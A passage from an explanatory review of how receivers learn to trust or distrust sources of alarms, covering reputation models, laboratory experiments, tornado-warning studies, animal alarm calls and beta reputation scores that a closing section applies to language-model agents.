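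An opportunistic firm gets the same guarantee, because it can keep its word as long as doing so is profitable. The result also doesn't apply directly to ordinary alarms, because a lookout can't make a wolf appear the way a firm can fulfill a promise. A lookout's honest mistake will therefore look like a broken promise.

### What each result requires

| Measure or strategy | Patience | Whose identity must last | What must become known |
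|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief after a lie | The source must care enough about future trust | The source's | A large enough share of lies |
| Punishment that survives renegotiation | Both must be patient, though this never gives the receiver its best outcome | Both | The true state, the report and the response |
| Growing stakes | Not needed if later stakes are large enough | Both | What the receiver did with the information |
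| Audits | The source must care enough about the future | Both | The truth of each checked report, and whether the receiver checked |
| Review over a long window | The source must be patient | The source's | Whether reports were accurate, with some error allowed |
| Partial honesty | The source must be very patient | The source's | The true state after each report |
| Keeping one's word | The source must be patient | The source's | Whether it did what it announced |

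## Laboratory experiments on trust and false alarms

Most of the models so far assume that receivers work out what a source would gain by lying, and when. Experimenters can test this in a laboratory because they control who has a reason to lie, how often alarms are false and what each side earns. In some experiments the source is a person who profits from misleading the receiver, while in others it is a forecast that is sometimes wrong but isn't meant to mislead. A false report can be a sign of dishonesty in the first kind of experiment but only of inaccuracy in the second, so evidence from one kind doesn't apply directly to the other.

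### Sobel's game with real players

The economists David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel ran a version of Sobel's game in Paris between 2007 and 2019 with 417 people, most of them undergraduates. Each game lasted twenty periods. Each period had the same rules and payoffs as the two-period example, with reports of 0 or 1 and a receiver who chose a number between them. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

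In the baseline sessions, ten receivers faced ten sources. Two sources were computers that always told the truth, and eight were people playing hostile sources. Receivers knew how many sources were computers and that the human sources lied half the time on average, but they didn't know what the human sources stood to gain. Each human source had to send between nine and eleven false reports over the twenty periods, so the average of one half was accurate by design. Everyone played five games, with a new random pairing each time.

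Of the human sources, 28% told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period, compared with about 14% in the equilibrium of Sobel's model. Sources that waited to lie earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, while those that lied earlier earned 292. In equilibrium, waiting would have earned no more than lying early. A source would have earned 225 if the receiver had ignored every report.

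Receivers reacted to a lie roughly as the model predicts. After they caught one, the numbers they chose were on average 0.475 away from the report, and a distance of 0.5 would mean ignoring it. Before any lie, the average distance fell slowly from 0.33 in the first period to about 0.285 in the fifth. It dropped to 0.11 by the ninth period but never went below 0.06, even after 18 true reports, when the source was almost certainly a computer.

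In the fifth period, receivers lost points by trusting sources with clean records too much. Out of 100 sources, 20 were computers and about 22 were people who had told the truth four times and were about to lie. Almost no human source told the truth in all five periods. A fifth report from a source with a clean record therefore had about a 53% chance of being false, but receivers acted as if the chance were about 29%. Acting that way would lose them about 155 points on average in that period, compared with 125 if they had ignored the report.

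### Assuming a constant rate of lying

Ettinger and Jehiel looked separately at the receivers who had seen no lie in the first four periods. Of these, 57% followed the reports more and more closely through the fifth period. Another 24% did the same for four periods, then became more cautious in the fifth. The cautious group earned 695 points over the five periods, and the trusting group earned 615.

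To explain this, Ettinger and Jehiel suppose that three quarters of the players, on both sides, reason coarsely. A coarse receiver, like the one at the end of the two-period example, applies the average lying rate of one half to every period, whatever the stake. The receiver starts with a 20% belief that the source is a computer, which rises with each of four true reports, to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%. The receiver then sees only a 10% chance that the fifth report will be false.

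A coarse source doesn't see that its report today affects how the receiver treats it tomorrow, so it lies at random half the time. The remaining quarter of players understand all this. As sources, they tell the truth four times and then lie. As receivers, they follow the reports for four periods and then treat the fifth report as equally likely to be true or false.

This account predicts that 27% of human sources will wait until the fifth period to lie and that they will earn about 371 points. Both predictions are close to what happened, but the first match is weak evidence because Ettinger and Jehiel chose the figure of one quarter to fit the sources' behaviour. The same figure is also close to the 24% of receivers who became cautious, which is stronger evidence.

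The account fits some of the details less well. It implies an average distance of 0.20 in the fifth period, so real receivers were more suspicious than it predicts. It also implies that sources who lied early would earn about 230 points, but they earned 292, probably because receivers who had caught a lie didn't all settle on 0.5. With squared losses, a receiver who sometimes trusts a known liar and sometimes does the opposite loses more than one who stays at 0.5.

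### Changing the game

Ettinger and Jehiel also changed the baseline in four ways. The table shows how many human sources told the truth until the fifth period and then lied.

| Version of the game | Predicted by Sobel's model | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14% | 28% |
| One source in ten is a computer | 8% | 25% |
| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Receivers know what sources gain | 14% | 19% |
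| Game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 5% |

Halving the number of computers should have made waiting much rarer, because receivers would have less reason to trust a clean record. It made little difference, which is consistent with sources and receivers not calculating an equilibrium. Doubling the weight of the fifth period should have made waiting more common, but made it somewhat less common. Ettinger and Jehiel count this drop against Sobel's model, although the observed 19% is almost exactly what the model predicts for that version.

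Neither theory explains the short game. Its sources behaved as if they were tossing a coin each time, which would produce four truths followed by a lie about 3% of the time. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that people reason differently in a simpler game. But the short game also had no quota of lies. In the twenty-period game, a source had to send about ten true reports, and sending them early sacrificed little. The quota may account for some of the 28%, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how often people would choose this plan freely.

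Receivers learned mainly by being deceived. In the last two baseline games, 74% of receivers who had never met a source that waited to lie still grew more trusting through the fifth period, and 3% became cautious. Among those who had met one, 48% grew more trusting and 30% became cautious.

Receivers learned faster when they knew what the sources stood to gain. In those sessions, 57% of receivers who had met a source who waited before lying became cautious in the fifth period, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. Sources who waited earned 375 and 386 points in the first two games, while those who lied earlier earned 298 and 257. From the third game on, waiting had no significant advantage. Knowing the sources' motives was not enough to protect receivers at first, but it seems to have helped them understand the trick once they had experienced it.

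### Leaders who hold back their advice

A source that deals with the same people repeatedly may lie less than it could so that they will listen later. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, studied this with groups of one adviser and five investors who stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, investors could keep 7 units or invest them. Those who invested each received one unit for every person who invested, plus the quality of the project, which was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5. The adviser saw a sometimes wrong estimate of the quality and recommended whether to invest.

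The adviser earned 10 if everybody invested in a project with a quality of at least 1, and 2 if anybody held back. Investors could gain only if the quality was 3 or more. If all five invested, each would get 6 instead of 7 when the quality was 1, and break even when it was 2. An adviser thinking only about the current round would therefore recommend every project that didn't appear to have a quality of 0.

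Most advisers were more careful. Cooper and colleagues found that they typically didn't recommend projects sure to harm investors, and often passed over projects that could succeed only if nearly everybody joined in. More investors followed a recommendation when the adviser made fewer recommendations, and an unprofitable recommendation significantly reduced the adviser's later influence.

In another version, a computer replaced the adviser and recommended every project whose estimated quality was above zero. Investors earned less than with human advisers. The computer made more recommendations than the humans did but earned no more, because investors followed them less reliably. Human advisers therefore lost nothing overall by recommending fewer projects.

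Advisers could also lose influence without having lied or made a mistake. If the quality was 3 and all five people invested, each got 8. If only three trusted the adviser and invested, each of those three got 6 and regretted it. The recommendation would have been good if everyone had followed it, but it failed because some people distrusted it, and that gave everybody a reason to trust the adviser less. An evacuation order that works only if most drivers leave early could have the same problem.

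Cooper and colleagues assigned advisers to new groups of investors who could see the advisers' history. Advisers who had previously given more bad advice had less influence, even after allowing for their results with the new group. Giving advisers more accurate information helped them more than letting investors check the advice afterwards. Better information prevents some of the honest mistakes that look like bad faith, though investors also seemed to trust well-informed advisers more from the start.

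### False alarms with nobody to blame

Experiments on honest error go back to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. He found that each false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to run a town's road maintenance. On each of 60 winter nights, a student could spend $1,000 of play money on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer aid advised the students, and the experimenters varied how likely freezing had to be before the aid recommended salt. Some students also saw the probability of freezing.

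LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports results for 354 students. The compliance score compares how often students acted as the aid advised with how often students without an aid happened to do the same. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference. The expected loss is the average amount a student's decisions would lose per night, given the true chances of freezing.

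| Aid recommends salt from | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezes missed | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, with probability | Expected loss, advice only | Expected loss, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 | $1,042 | $997 |

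Students followed the most alarmist aid less than the one set at 20%, and they made worse decisions. Those who received only advice from the alarmist aid lost $1,084 a night, the same as students with no aid. In PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn call this the first evidence they knew of from a controlled experiment for a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. They described the effect as moderate.

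The cause is harder to establish, because the share of false alarms was similar for these two aids, at 68% for the alarmist aid and 64% for the one set at 20%. The alarmist aid also recommended salt on 11 more nights, including nights when salting wasn't worth the money. Students may have been reacting to how often it recommended spending money, as well as to how often it was wrong.

Roulston and Smith had argued that forecasters might get more people to comply by warning only when the danger was more likely. In this experiment, raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality. At 40%, the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and compliance fell again. Students were right to disregard that aid some of the time, because always following it would have raised their expected loss from $1,042 to about $1,138 a night.

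All four aids were wrong more often than right when they recommended salt, so the experiment can't show how people treat a source whose alarms are mostly true.

### How much a false alarm should matter

A larger experiment compared false alarms with missed ones. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, recruited 2,000 people online in the United Kingdom. In each of ten seasons, participants had 500 points and lost them all if the season was extreme, unless they had bought protection. A forecast gave the chance of an extreme season and included a warning if that chance was 60% or more.

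Participants then named the most they would pay for protection. The computer drew a price at random, and they bought protection at that price only if it was no higher than the amount they had named. Participants do best under this rule by naming what protection is worth to them, so their answers measure small changes in trust that a yes-or-no choice would not show.

One third of the participants got accurate forecasts for nine seasons. Another third got forecasts that gave warnings for many low risks, and the rest got forecasts that gave no warning for many high risks. None of the participants knew how accurate their forecasts were. In the tenth season all three groups got accurate forecasts, so any difference between the groups that season came from their earlier experience.

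| Earlier forecasts | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many missed alarms | 349 | 202 |

False alarms reduced what people would pay after a warning by 25 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, a clear but small cry-wolf effect. False alarms didn't change what people would pay when there was no warning. Missed alarms made people pay more with or without a warning, as if they had concluded that the forecasts understated every risk.

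The record justified a much larger drop. In the group with many false alarms, 58% of warnings had been false, compared with 25% in the accurate group. Someone who cared only about average points and judged a new warning solely by these frequencies would offer about 211 points in the first group and 373 in the second, a difference of 162. The participants' offers differed by only 25. They had some reason not to rely entirely on the record, since they had seen only seven or eight warnings each and had a stated probability in front of them. Even so, they seem to have trusted an unreliable source too much, the opposite of the mistake that Roulston and Smith saw in the fable's villagers.

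One lie made the Paris receivers almost ignore a source, while several false alarms lowered the British participants' offers by only 8%. Both reactions are in the direction the models predict, because a computer in Paris never made a false report and a weather forecast often does. But none of these experiments showed two groups the same record and told only one of them that the source had lied, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from resentment of lying and how much from correct reasoning about what a false report proves.

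Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also compared early and recent experiences in an unplanned analysis. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced payments about as much as those in the last three, whereas recent missed alarms mattered more than early ones. They interpret the false-alarm result as a sign that people don't regain lost trust, but it could equally be sound reasoning. If a source's reliability never changes, Bayes' rule gives old and new false alarms the same weight.

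Continuing to distrust a source is a mistake once the source improves. In an earlier road-salting experiment, LeClerc gave some students inaccurate forecasts followed by better ones, and their trust didn't recover.

### Stating the probability

In the road-salting experiment, telling people how likely the danger was helped more than reducing false alarms did. With the aid set at 20%, adding the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected loss from $1,050 to $991 a night, although the aid's record was the same in both groups. Unlike the villagers in Woods's parable, these students may have understood that a mild night didn't prove a stated 30% chance wrong.

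In the British experiment, too, the stated probability affected payments more than the source's record did. People who had seen many false alarms still offered more as the probability rose, at about the same rate as those who had seen accurate forecasts. Those who had seen many missed alarms responded less to the probability once they got a warning. They made fairly high offers even when it was near the bottom of the warning range.

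A stated probability can also discourage people from acting on a small risk that is worth acting on. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. They apparently took "20%" to mean that nothing would happen. Many emergencies are this unlikely or much less likely, so a source that states a low probability should probably also say how bad the event would be and how likely it must be to justify acting.

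This advice is for honest sources. A hostile source can state any probability it likes, and people in these experiments responded to the stated number even when the forecasts had been systematically exaggerated.

### Small payments and short sessions

The Paris players earned between €8 and €27.80 for about an hour and a half. The British participants spent about ten minutes on the experiment and earned £4.95 on average, including a fixed £2. The students who salted roads risked only a small cash prize. Nobody could lose a house or a child by ignoring an alarm, and the most lopsided choice had a threshold of 17%, whereas the threshold for a deadly threat might be 0.1%. We can therefore learn little from these results about receivers who would act on almost any chance of saving a life. We also can't tell from them whether a source's honesty when a few euros are at stake predicts its honesty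 when a fortune is.

Evidence from people with more to lose suggests that the stakes matter. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, ran forecast games with 1,212 coffee farmers in India and also studied a real forecast service that phoned more than 27,000 farmers. In the games, farmers relied less on forecasts after one proved wrong. In the real service, false alarms and other errors discouraged farmers most if they lacked working irrigation or grew a more weather-sensitive variety of coffee.

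Short sessions also leave out the long time real sources take to build trust. A hostile source in the Paris experiment had to behave well for only four periods, and it knew exactly when the large stake would come. Receivers who learned from being deceived played their next game within the hour, against the same kind of opponent. The experiment doesn't show whether they would remember the lesson a year later or recognize the same trick in a different setting.

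Most importantly, people in a laboratory have to look at the next report. The Indian farmers could ignore the telephone, and Surendra and colleagues found that they were 15% less likely to answer after a false alarm. A farmer who stops answering no longer hears the forecasts that would show the service had improved. Later errors had a 36% smaller effect on farmers whose first forecasts had been right.

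## Field evidence: public warnings, automatic alarms and animal alarm calls

Outside the laboratory, people who ignore a true alarm can lose their homes or their lives. But researchers can't choose how many false alarms each person hears, so places with unreliable warnings may also differ in other ways that affect how people respond. Animals are easier to experiment on, because researchers can use a hidden loudspeaker to make any member of a group seem to raise a false alarm.

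Much of the evidence about people comes from tornado warnings in the United States. The National Weather Service, which issues them, counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Its *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) gives a false-alarm ratio of 74% for 2004 and 77% for 2005.

The National Weather Service now aims for a false-alarm ratio of 71% or less for tornado warnings. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that it had met its false-alarm goal in nine of the last twelve years but had consistently missed its goals for how many tornadoes it warns of and how early. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, by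 2017 forecasters had started to wait for stronger evidence before warning but had not become more skilful. Waiting saves lives only if false alarms make people ignore true warnings, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

### Three studies of tornado warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado deaths and injuries in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned households within a month of 17 storms or warnings to ask what they had done. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys with a total of 4,162 participants in twelve southeastern states.

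Only the second and third studies also measured how common people thought false alarms were. The table's figures for these two studies, calculated from the published coefficients, show how the odds of taking protective action change when a ratio is ten percentage points higher.

| Study | Data | Higher actual ratio | Higher perceived ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries for a rise of one standard deviation | Not studied |
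| Trainor and colleagues | 804 households, 2008–2010 | Odds of acting 18% lower | No clear effect |
| Lim and colleagues | Four surveys, 2016 | No clear effect | Odds of acting 8% higher |

### Deaths where warnings are often false

The casualty study measures the most important outcome but provides the least direct evidence of why it happens. Simmons and Sutter allowed for other influences, including each tornado's strength and how much warning people had. The effect remained when they measured the false-alarm ratio over different areas and periods. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio between 1986 and 2004 reduced deaths by 4–11%.

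But they didn't observe whether anybody took shelter. An office that issues many false alarms may also word its warnings badly or send them to the wrong places, and either could raise deaths even if nobody had lost trust. IDA's *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025), a summary of the evaluation by Bewley and colleagues, reports that performance varies widely even between offices with similar tornado activity. Local climate therefore can't explain all the differences in false-alarm ratios, and differences in office quality might explain some of the deaths.

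Simmons and Sutter also considered whether forecasters should warn more readily, which would give people more warning of real tornadoes but produce more false alarms. The two effects on casualties were about the same size, so they concluded that the agency couldn't reduce casualties by changing how readily it warns. If they are right, the recent policy of warning less readily has probably made little difference to the number of deaths. If false alarms have no effect on behaviour, the policy has increased deaths, because forecasters miss more tornadoes and the reduction in false alarms doesn't make people more likely to respond to warnings.

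### What households did after a warning

Trainor and colleagues came closer to observing behaviour because they surveyed households that had just been through a real storm. Earlier surveys had often asked people what they would do in an imaginary storm, or about events long past.

False alarms seemed to discourage taking shelter more than less protective responses. When a county's false-alarm ratio was ten points higher, the odds that a household took shelter rather than doing nothing were 39% lower. The odds that it looked for more information or protected its property, rather than doing nothing, were 24% lower.

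Other factors mattered at least as much as the false-alarm ratio. Households without a family emergency plan were less likely to act, and the difference was as large as that associated with a 38-point higher false-alarm ratio. Households without children were also less likely to act.

Trainor and colleagues call this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the false-alarm ratio and protective behaviour, but urge considerable caution. Only 11% of the sampled telephone numbers led to an interview, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with about 13% of people in their counties. The respondents also came from only 17 events, so some other difference between those communities could have produced the pattern.

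The 17 events also differed greatly in danger. Two were false alarms, while others included tornadoes with the second-highest strength rating. The analysis didn't adjust for this, and each county's false-alarm ratio covered three years that included the year of the event. A real tornado would therefore lower the county's ratio and give people more reason to shelter, while a false alarm would do the opposite. Some of the apparent effect of past false alarms may come from the event itself.

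### A real disagreement

Lim and colleagues' results conflict with this finding. In their surveys, the odds of acting were 3–6% higher where the actual ratio was ten points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their published margins of error make a fall of more than about 6% unlikely. Trainor and colleagues estimated a fall of 18%, with a margin of error running from about 6% to 29%, so the two studies' ranges barely overlap.

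Memory may explain part of the difference. The southeastern participants described their response to an alert that could have come years earlier, and people tend to remember having behaved sensibly. They were also paid members of an online panel, while the earlier study reached people by landline.

The southeastern participants also gave mixed accounts of how they respond to false alarms. After one, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of them, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Participants could give several reasons for not having acted in the past. Of these, 1,341 said they hadn't believed the storm was a threat, 868 said previous experience had shown they weren't in danger, and 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate. The answers about previous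 experience may describe a cry-wolf effect that people don't think of as distrust.

Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a tornado warning when they are undecided. This seems reasonable when a missed tornado could kill people and sheltering takes only a few minutes. But their evidence is too weak to show that false alarms can increase indefinitely without harm.

### Why actual and perceived ratios give different answers

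On average, the southeastern participants thought that 39% of their tornado warnings were false alarms, but the actual average for their counties was 87–88%. About 30% of participants lived in counties where no tornado had followed any warning in the previous five years. Participants' estimates had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with the actual false-alarm ratios in their counties. Similarly, 65% of Trainor and colleagues' respondents rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although most of the counties had false-alarm ratios above 50%.

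One reason is that the weather service doesn't tell residents when a warning was a false alarm, and they don't go out to check. A resident who hears a siren, sees heavy rain and later hears of damage in the next town may count the warning as true.

Residents also receive too few warnings to learn their county's false-alarm ratio. The southeastern counties averaged fewer than 13 warnings in five years. Suppose a resident correctly remembers 13 warnings, of which 11 were false alarms and 2 came before tornadoes. This record is only about 1.1 times as likely if the county's long-run ratio is 80% as it is if the ratio is 90%, so the resident could hardly tell which of the two is correct.

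People don't agree on what a false alarm is. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41% described a justified warning of something that didn't happen as predicted, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. Another 7% meant a test or a faulty siren, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

Trust can also affect how common people think false alarms are. Respondents with more trust in their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer, whatever the actual ratio. If trust shapes what people remember, a link between perceived false alarms and behaviour doesn't prove that false alarms changed the behaviour.

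This helps to explain an odd result from the southeastern surveys, that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Two of the surveys included a question about whether false alarms "occur frequently" in the participant's area, which concerns their number as much as their proportion. A county with 30 false alarms in 40 warnings has the same ratio as one with 3 in 4, but its residents have ten times as many false alarms to remember. People who follow the weather closely may notice more false alarms and also be readier to take shelter. If participants had been thinking of a ratio, those who reported more false alarms should also have rated the alerts as less accurate, but Lim and colleagues found almost no relation between perceived false alarms and perceived accuracy. People who rated the alerts as more accurate were also more likely to act.

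Two other surveys did find that people who noticed more false alarms responded less. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought their warning system inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Unlike the other two surveys, theirs found that perceptions partly followed people's actual experience. Lim and colleagues also describe a survey of students in Nebraska by Jauernic and van den Broeke, in which those who perceived a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to seek shelter. By contrast, Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022) mention a study by Lindell and colleagues that found false alarms had no effect on people's intentions to shelter.

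A study that uses the actual ratio can detect effects that people aren't aware of, such as a habit of staying put during warnings, but researchers may mistake other differences between counties for an effect of false alarms. Using the perceived ratio shows what people believe, but not easily whether the warnings led them to believe it. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same households through a series of warnings and record what people heard, what they thought had happened and what they did next. Trainor and colleagues recommend a study over time for this reason. Bewley and colleagues found that the weather service's parent agency doesn't assess how well its communication of tornado watches and warnings works.

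### One very large false alarm

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly told people by phone and television that a ballistic missile was on its way. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, summarizes research on how people reacted. They looked for more information and watched what others were doing. Some became fatalistic, and some had lasting symptoms of traumatic stress.

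People took this unfamiliar alarm seriously, but we can't infer from the event how they would respond to the next one. Mackie distinguishes a single false alarm from a long series, and says that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond no less readily to a later warning. Agencies should therefore explain their mistakes. In the terms of the earlier models, the receiver learns from a good explanation that the source made an honest error of a kind it can correct.

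Even a hostile source can give an explanation, so an explanation is worth more when someone else can confirm it, as an outside investigator could after the Hawaii alert.

### Controllers who could see for themselves

An automatic system warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 of these alerts at American control centres that handle aircraft between airports. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% at one centre to 58% at another.

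Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded to them more slowly. In many cases, controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

They could do this because they had the aircraft on their own screens. They could judge each alert from the positions and directions of the two planes, without relying on the system's past accuracy. The villagers in the fable couldn't see the pasture from where they worked, so they had only the boy's shout and his record to go on. False alarms probably do the least harm when the receiver can check each one quickly and independently.

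The evidence from hospital monitors is less reassuring. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses who had heard more of these unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours took longer to respond to a new alarm.

This is consistent with a cry-wolf effect, but a nurse with many alarms also has more work, which alone could cause delays. On the ward, nearly all the alarms that nurses answered slowly needed no action, so the study shows slower responses to alarms in general, not to emergencies in particular. A nurse who learns to recognize harmless alarms might answer them slowly and still hurry to the rare dangerous one.

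Some people respond to fewer alarms than they should. In experiments by James Bliss that Lim and colleagues cite, people responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. When a quarter of a system's alarms are true, someone who does this answers about a quarter of all its alarms. But if a real emergency would be bad enough to justify answering one of these alarms, it justifies answering all of them, so people who respond this way will miss emergencies even when they have judged the system's accuracy correctly.

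### Monkeys that remember who called

Vervet monkeys in East Africa give different calls for different dangers and recognize one another's voices. The primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth (1988) used these calls to test whether monkeys would stop believing a particular caller.

The monkeys have two calls that sound different but both signal that a neighbouring group is approaching. Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played a recording of one monkey giving the first call when no neighbours were near, until the listeners paid little attention. When they then played the second call, the listeners largely ignored it if it came from the same monkey but responded if it came from a different one.

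The listeners had apparently learned that this individual was unreliable about neighbours. Boredom alone can't explain their response, because the second call was a new sound. A deceiver could not have escaped their distrust by switching to another call with the same meaning.

However, when Cheney and Seyfarth did the same with alarm calls for leopards and eagles, listeners that had learned to ignore one monkey's leopard alarms still responded to its eagle alarms. This makes sense if the caller is honest but bad at recognizing leopards, since it may still be good at recognizing eagles. It makes less sense if the caller is lying, because a hostile source's reports are suspect on every subject, and a vervet that lied for gain could keep deceiving listeners by switching to a different alarm.

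James Hare and Brent Atkins (2001) also found that young Richardson's ground squirrels in Canada kept track of individual callers. The researchers played one squirrel's alarm calls together with a mock predator and another squirrel's calls with no predator. The young squirrels were later more watchful when they heard the caller whose alarms had come with the mock predator than when they heard the other. Keeping track of callers lets squirrels continue to benefit from reliable neighbours' alarms after hearing several false ones from another squirrel.

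In both experiments, the researchers created the history of false alarms by playing calls through a loudspeaker. The monkeys and squirrels whose calls they used hadn't deceived anybody, so the results show how listeners treat an unreliable caller but not whether real callers exploit their listeners.

### Drongos that change the alarm

Fork-tailed drongos exploit their listeners. These African birds follow other animals, including another bird, the pied babbler, and give alarm calls when they see a predator. They also give false alarms when another animal has found something good to eat. The victim runs for cover, and the drongo takes the food.

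Tom Flower and colleagues (2014) studied wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert and asked why victims don't learn to ignore the birds' false alarms. Drongos have their own alarm calls and also copy those of many other species. When a drongo tried to rob the same victim again, it often switched to a different alarm, particularly if the last attempt had failed, and it was more likely to succeed if it switched.

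The researchers tested the effect of switching call types by playing alarm calls to babblers. When the babblers heard the same type of call three times in a row, they went back to feeding sooner after the third. When the third call was a different type, they responded to it as strongly as before.

The babblers' distrust therefore depended at least partly on the type of call, and a deceiver could escape it by changing calls. Suppose a listener stops believing after three false alarms. A caller with ten types of call can fool the listener three times if the listener keeps one record for each caller, but thirty times if it keeps a separate record for each type of call. Copying other species may also help the drongo because the victim may not know that the alarm came from a drongo.

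Keeping a separate record for each caller would protect the listener better, but only if the listener can recognize the caller. The vervets could do this because they knew each monkey's voice. A listener that can't identify the source has to judge an alarm by the record of that type of claim, and a hostile source that can make enough different types of claim can then keep switching to one it hasn't yet discredited.

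The babblers may also be right to keep fleeing when drongos call, even though drongos use some false alarms to steal their food. A known liar, like the shepherd boy, can still be worth heeding if some of the alarms are true, and missing a predator is much worse for a babbler than losing a meal. A drongo can go on stealing as long as it gives enough true alarms to make fleeing worthwhile and takes only small items from any one victim.

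### Liars and honest mistakes

Among the sources in these studies, only the drongo lies for its own gain. Unlike Sobel's enemy, it mixes many small lies with its true alarms. The experiments show that a liar can keep an audience for a long time if listening to it remains worthwhile, but they don't show that the drongo gives true alarms in order to be believed later.

The human studies concern sources that have no reason to deceive, such as weather services and heart monitors. As in the laboratory experiments with forecasts, researchers therefore measured the effects of honest error, which are a poor guide to how much to trust a known liar.

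Some residents do suspect lies. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 35% of respondents defined a false alarm as a warning without good cause. Some of them meant an honest mistake, such as a spotter thinking he had seen a tornado, while others meant a deliberate lie. One said, "they lied to us." The 35% as a group were not clearly less likely to act than respondents who thought false alarms were justified. But the group included both people who suspected lies and people who suspected mistakes, and the survey had asked them only what the term meant, not whether they thought their own forecasters were dishonest.

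Most people seem to react to an ordinary false alarm with relief. Lim and colleagues asked participants how they felt during a tornado warning and after one that proved false. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.6 points higher after the false alarm and gratitude was 1.4 points higher, while anger hardly changed. The villagers in the fable also learned that their sheep were safe, but from a boy who was laughing at them. Residents who found out that a forecaster had invented a tornado might be much angrier, and much slower to take shelter the next time.

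## Scoring rules for sources and simulated attacks on them

The residents and animals in the field studies had only their memories of past alarms. A trading website or an AI agent can store every report and calculate a score, so someone has to choose a formula. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) presents a well-known one designed for online trade. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for language-model agents.

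### Counting good and bad reports

The beta system keeps two numbers for each source, r for good reports and s for bad ones. The score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With no reports, the score is 0.5, because the uniform prior treats every possible rate of truthful reporting as equally likely. Seven good reports and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. A record of 79 good reports and 19 bad ones also gives 0.8, but that score is much more certain, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 instead of about 0.12. A receiver that looks only at the score loses this information.

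Suppose a source sends twenty true reports on trivial matters. Its score rises to 21/22, or about 0.95. It then tells one serious lie, and its score falls only to 21/23, or about 0.91.

The formula is sound if the source tells the truth at the same rate on every subject. The score estimates that rate, not the reputation μ. A hostile source that saves its lie for an important matter has no constant rate, so the score misleads the receiver, just as the average lying rate misled many of the Paris players.

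Jøsang and Ismail mention a real attempt of this kind, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of the men had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving feedback more weight when more money is involved. If each trivial report counts as 1 and the serious lie counts as 100, the lie lowers the score to 21/122, or about 0.17, but only after the receiver has believed it.

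The choice of unit also matters, because the prior counts as two reports. If the serious matter counts as 1 and each trivial report as 0.01, twenty trivial truths raise the score only from 0.50 to 0.55. The receiver would then be rightly cautious before the lie. But it would also give the source a score of 0.55 when the next report was trivial, despite that perfect record on trivial matters, so no single score suits both kinds of claim.

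### Forgetting old reports

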